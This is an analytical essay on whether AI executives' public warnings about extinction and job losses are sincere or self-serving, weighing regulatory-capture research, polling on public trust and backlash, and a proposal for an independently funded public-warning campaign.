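In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms by which the industry influences regulation, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and the hiring of former officials. They then searched for these mechanisms in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all held between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances, most of which involved either attempts to influence the public debate or disputed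 interpretations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

The most common arguments that accompanied these efforts were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. Most of the arguments were not about danger, which counts against the idea that fear is the industry's main tool for influencing laws. Companies that wanted to frighten legislators into regulating would be unlikely to spend so much effort arguing that regulation is harmful.

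However, the study can't establish how much influence the companies had. Birhane and colleagues call it descriptive and don't claim to measure the extent of capture. Its counts of instances in news articles also depend on what journalists chose to report, and 75 of the 100 articles came from a single agency, Reuters. The team counts arguments against regulation as signs of capture, although some people make those arguments sincerely and are sometimes right. According to TUN's *Study*, Zeerak Talat, the senior researcher, told the University of Edinburgh that the findings hint that corporate influence takes power away from citizens but don't prove it.

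Like the arguments, the political spending doesn't fit Bode's theory well. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support candidates friendly to AI and to lobby for light regulation. Meta has paid for advertisements that present data centres as a benefit to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. If OpenAI's leaders had wanted their warnings to produce strict laws, its president would have had no reason to pay for a campaign against such laws, unless the aim was to block most laws and shape the rest.

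Headlines about extinction did not distract readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which counts against Bender's claim about distraction. The distraction could still happen in newsrooms, where companies have unusual access. In an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI, cited by Birhane and colleagues, journalists quoted people from companies far more than anyone else, and none of the 25 most-quoted people and organisations came from civil society.

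### If they believe it, why don't they stop?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines the Ford Motor Company announcing that its trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious manufacturers exist. He argues that if the AI companies believe their products might devastate humanity, they should stop immediately and do everything they can to stop their competitors, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

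A third answer, from Amodei, is that a careful company should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do. Newport anticipates this argument in his example, but the example works better for trucks than for AI. Ford could keep its customers safe by no longer selling a truck that catches fire, whatever other manufacturers did, but people would still be exposed to competitors' AI if Anthropic shut down. A company could therefore believe its own warnings and still have a reason to keep building AI.

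It is also a convenient reason, since every company in a race can say the others are worse. We can judge how seriously a company takes this reason by whether it supports binding limits on everyone, including itself. Newport would presumably ask for more than Amodei's call to slow down.

The history of the fossil fuel industry also weakens the argument that only a cynic could carry on. A reader of Newport's article pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and continued anyway. They hid what they knew and are not a moral example, but they show that people can believe in a danger and keep profiting from it.

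### Can a warning be profitable and true?

A profit motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it false. Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI is extremely dangerous at 20%. She thinks executives would warn the public 80% of the time if AI were that dangerous, and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing a warning should then raise her estimate to 50% (0.16 / 0.32). If she later learns that warnings attract investors, she might decide that executives would give one 60% of the time even if AI weren't extremely dangerous. The same warning should then raise her estimate only to 25% (0.16 / 0.64).

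Warnings from people with nothing to sell are better evidence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since. The AI researchers surveyed that year also took the risk of extinction seriously, with a median estimate of 5%. Executives therefore didn't invent the concern, even if they use it. But the researchers are not fully independent, because the industry pays for much of the field. Birhane and colleagues describe academics who draw company salaries while publishing under their universities' names, and companies that sponsor the main conferences on algorithmic harm. Other computer scientists, including Newport, reject the idea that current products are leading towards a catastrophe.

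Some warnings, such as Coxon's resignation, are also clearly bad for the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that week that the AI companies were "in full panic" and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Earlier in the year, several chief executives had told Axios privately that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI. Their nervousness is a good reason to doubt that the companies were alarming the public on purpose, at least by 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2023, when executives could warn about extinction with little risk that voters would act on it.

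### Did the warnings cause the backlash?

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued on the podcast *All-In* and on X that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI. He also said Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*. Zhitong Finance's *Anthropic CEO Rejects "Pessimistic Remarks Trigger AI Backlash"* (2026) adds that Baker blamed the warnings particularly for opposition to data centres.

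Amodei replied on 15 August in a long post on X. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but blamed "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He said that he had written as much about the benefits of AI as about its risks, and that people who post clips on social media pick out the gloomy parts. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes at length on his blog (Willison, 2026), Amodei rejected a cheerful marketing campaign because he thought that most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that only curing it would help.

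Both men had a stake in their answers, since Baker invests in technology and Amodei was defending himself. We can test their explanations against the polls.

The backlash did not begin in 2023, when Altman and Hinton were warning about extinction, as it should have if those warnings had caused it. Fortune (2026) reported no significant public backlash when Hinton resigned. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, before rising to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The extinction warnings of September 2026 reached far more people than those of 2023, yet the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was about the same at the end of that month as in March.

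Baker has a better case if he means warnings about jobs. Birnbaum reports that in March 2026, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier. Amodei had warned in January that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Unemployment was low and steady at about 4.3% (Platformer, 2026), so most people's fear can't have come from losing their own jobs. It may have come from executives like Amodei, but it could also have come from employers who blamed AI for layoffs, or from friends who couldn't find work.

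The polls give less support to his claim about data centres. In the March survey, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Platformer considers fear of job losses a main cause of the opposition, so the reasons people gave may be incomplete. But few people would need a warning from Amodei to object to a data centre's noise.

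Amodei's explanation has the opposite weakness, because distrust that goes back decades can't by itself explain why opinion changed within a year. The share of Americans who trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Over the same period, the share expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives rose by 11 points. But trust in AI's answers differs from trust in the companies, and Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly did fall in 2026.

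Perhaps long-standing distrust made people more willing to believe the worst when data centres and stories of job losses arrived. Both explanations would then be partly true, and no existing poll measures how much each contributes. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. Axios cites a Stanford report in which over 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. Baker could attribute the gap to what American executives say, and Amodei to Americans' distrust of companies.

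### Should AI companies copy the airlines?

Gioino (2026) makes a more general argument against warnings in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. By the 1930s, American airlines were leaving out of their advertisements anything that might suggest a crash, including mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats. In 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to an aviation security expert, this persuaded the whole industry to give up the word "safe". Gioino concludes that Anthropic makes people think of danger whenever it talks about safety. She mentions its television advertisement, which opened with a burning house and showed rows of tombstones. Altman at first took it for satire.

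Gioino argues by analogy. She cites no evidence that airlines sold more tickets after they stopped mentioning safety, or that Anthropic's advertisement made anyone more afraid of AI. She may still be right about how to sell a product. But when airlines stopped advertising their safety, passengers lost very little information, because governments inspected aircraft and investigated crashes. If AI companies stopped talking about danger while nobody else had the power to inspect their systems, they would move closer to what the cigarette companies did.

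### Do people believe the companies?

Most Americans don't trust the AI company leaders giving the warnings. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% had a lot of trust.

Yet many people who distrust the leaders still worry about the danger. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 47% of Americans must have been in both groups (73 + 74 − 100). They may have heard about the danger from someone else, or they may find it more believable when a company admits it against its own interest. They may also be worried precisely because they don't trust the people in charge.

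The last possibility fits an earlier study of attitudes to scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes surveys that asked a national sample of Americans to rate different kinds of scientists on qualities such as credibility, prudence and freedom from bias. Respondents rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted that AI scientists were prudent and thought AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences. The ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025.

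An executive who says that his product might escape human control may seem more honest and, for the same reason, more reckless. A company that hopes candour will win trust may therefore gain trust in its honesty but lose trust in its prudence. Quinnipiac's question doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of trust, so we can't tell whether the 74% think that AI leaders lie or that they take too many risks.

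The Annenberg researchers also found that attitudes to AI were less partisan than attitudes to science in general, but that may be changing. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, Democrats and Republicans had switched places in their confidence, although the overall level had barely moved. Majorities of both parties' supporters (62% and 57%) still wanted strict regulation.

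We lack an experiment that gives people the same warning under different names. The nearest is probably *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. The three authors' passages also differed in argument and style, so the design can't separate the effect of the author from that of the text. Kestin and Soares tested a speaker from outside the industry, but did not have an executive give the same talk to another audience. In Engagious's focus groups, conservatives found a real break-in more convincing than executives' warnings, but the two differed in content as well as source.

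Researchers could test this properly and cheaply by taking one article about the danger of AI and randomly attributing it to a chief executive, a former employee, a university scientist or nobody. With about 400 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. They should ask whether readers believe the warning, trust the author and support regulation. To test the marketing theory, they should also ask business customers how much they would pay for the company's product, since fear might put off the public but attract these customers.

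### Who should pay for the warnings?

In *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era* (2026), Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman, who used to advise members of the Federal Trade Commission, call for an independent campaign modelled on the anti-smoking "truth" campaign. They point out that most of what the public hears about AI comes from companies with little financial reason to make their users sceptical. They propose that American states pay for the campaign out of legal settlements with technology companies. After victims had received compensation, part of the money would go into a "Digital Resilience Fund" for independent watchdogs, school lessons and training for workers.

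Lawsuits against social media companies may soon make a lot of money available. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading parents about child safety, and 41 state attorneys general are suing over the design of social media platforms. Laroia and Slaiman don't want this money to go into general budgets, as the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 did. The Commission could not legally have spent that money on educating consumers.

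The proposal resembles the "truth" campaign in its funding more than its content. "Truth" attacked the tobacco companies, while Laroia and Slaiman mostly want to teach people to recognise fake images, resist scams and remember that a chatbot can be wrong. These skills are useful, and they give people something to do, which frightening messages need to include. But they protect people only from today's products, not from a system that escapes human control. Settlement money must also usually address the harm in the lawsuit, so money from a case about children and chatbots could pay for school lessons but probably not for a campaign about extinction.

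Laroia and Slaiman also claim that the "truth" campaign, along with new laws, permanently changed American behaviour. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since even the campaign's own evaluators credited it with only about a fifth of the fall in youth smoking.

The 1998 tobacco settlement gave campaigners the companies' internal files as well as money. An AI fund without access to company records would have to rely on what the companies chose to announce, and in the Medicare case the announcements were incomplete and late. States that settle with AI companies could ask for internal incident reports in addition to money.

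No organisation that might run public warnings is ideal. AI companies know the most about their systems, but Philip Morris's youth programme illustrates the risk of letting a company control a prevention campaign. Governments can compel companies to disclose, though the Australian government had worries about when the public should find out. Campaign groups are free of both commercial and government interests, but they depend on donors and usually start with a firm view of how dangerous AI is.

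It might help to separate reporting what happened from telling the public what it means. A law could require companies to report incidents to a regulator within a fixed time of discovering them. With a three-day limit, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare portal by 15 August instead of 10 September, although no deadline would have helped before OpenAI knew about the incident. An independent fund could then explain the incidents to the public, with a board on which neither the companies nor the government held a majority. The fund should have outsiders evaluate its campaigns, to avoid the objections that met the main study of "truth".
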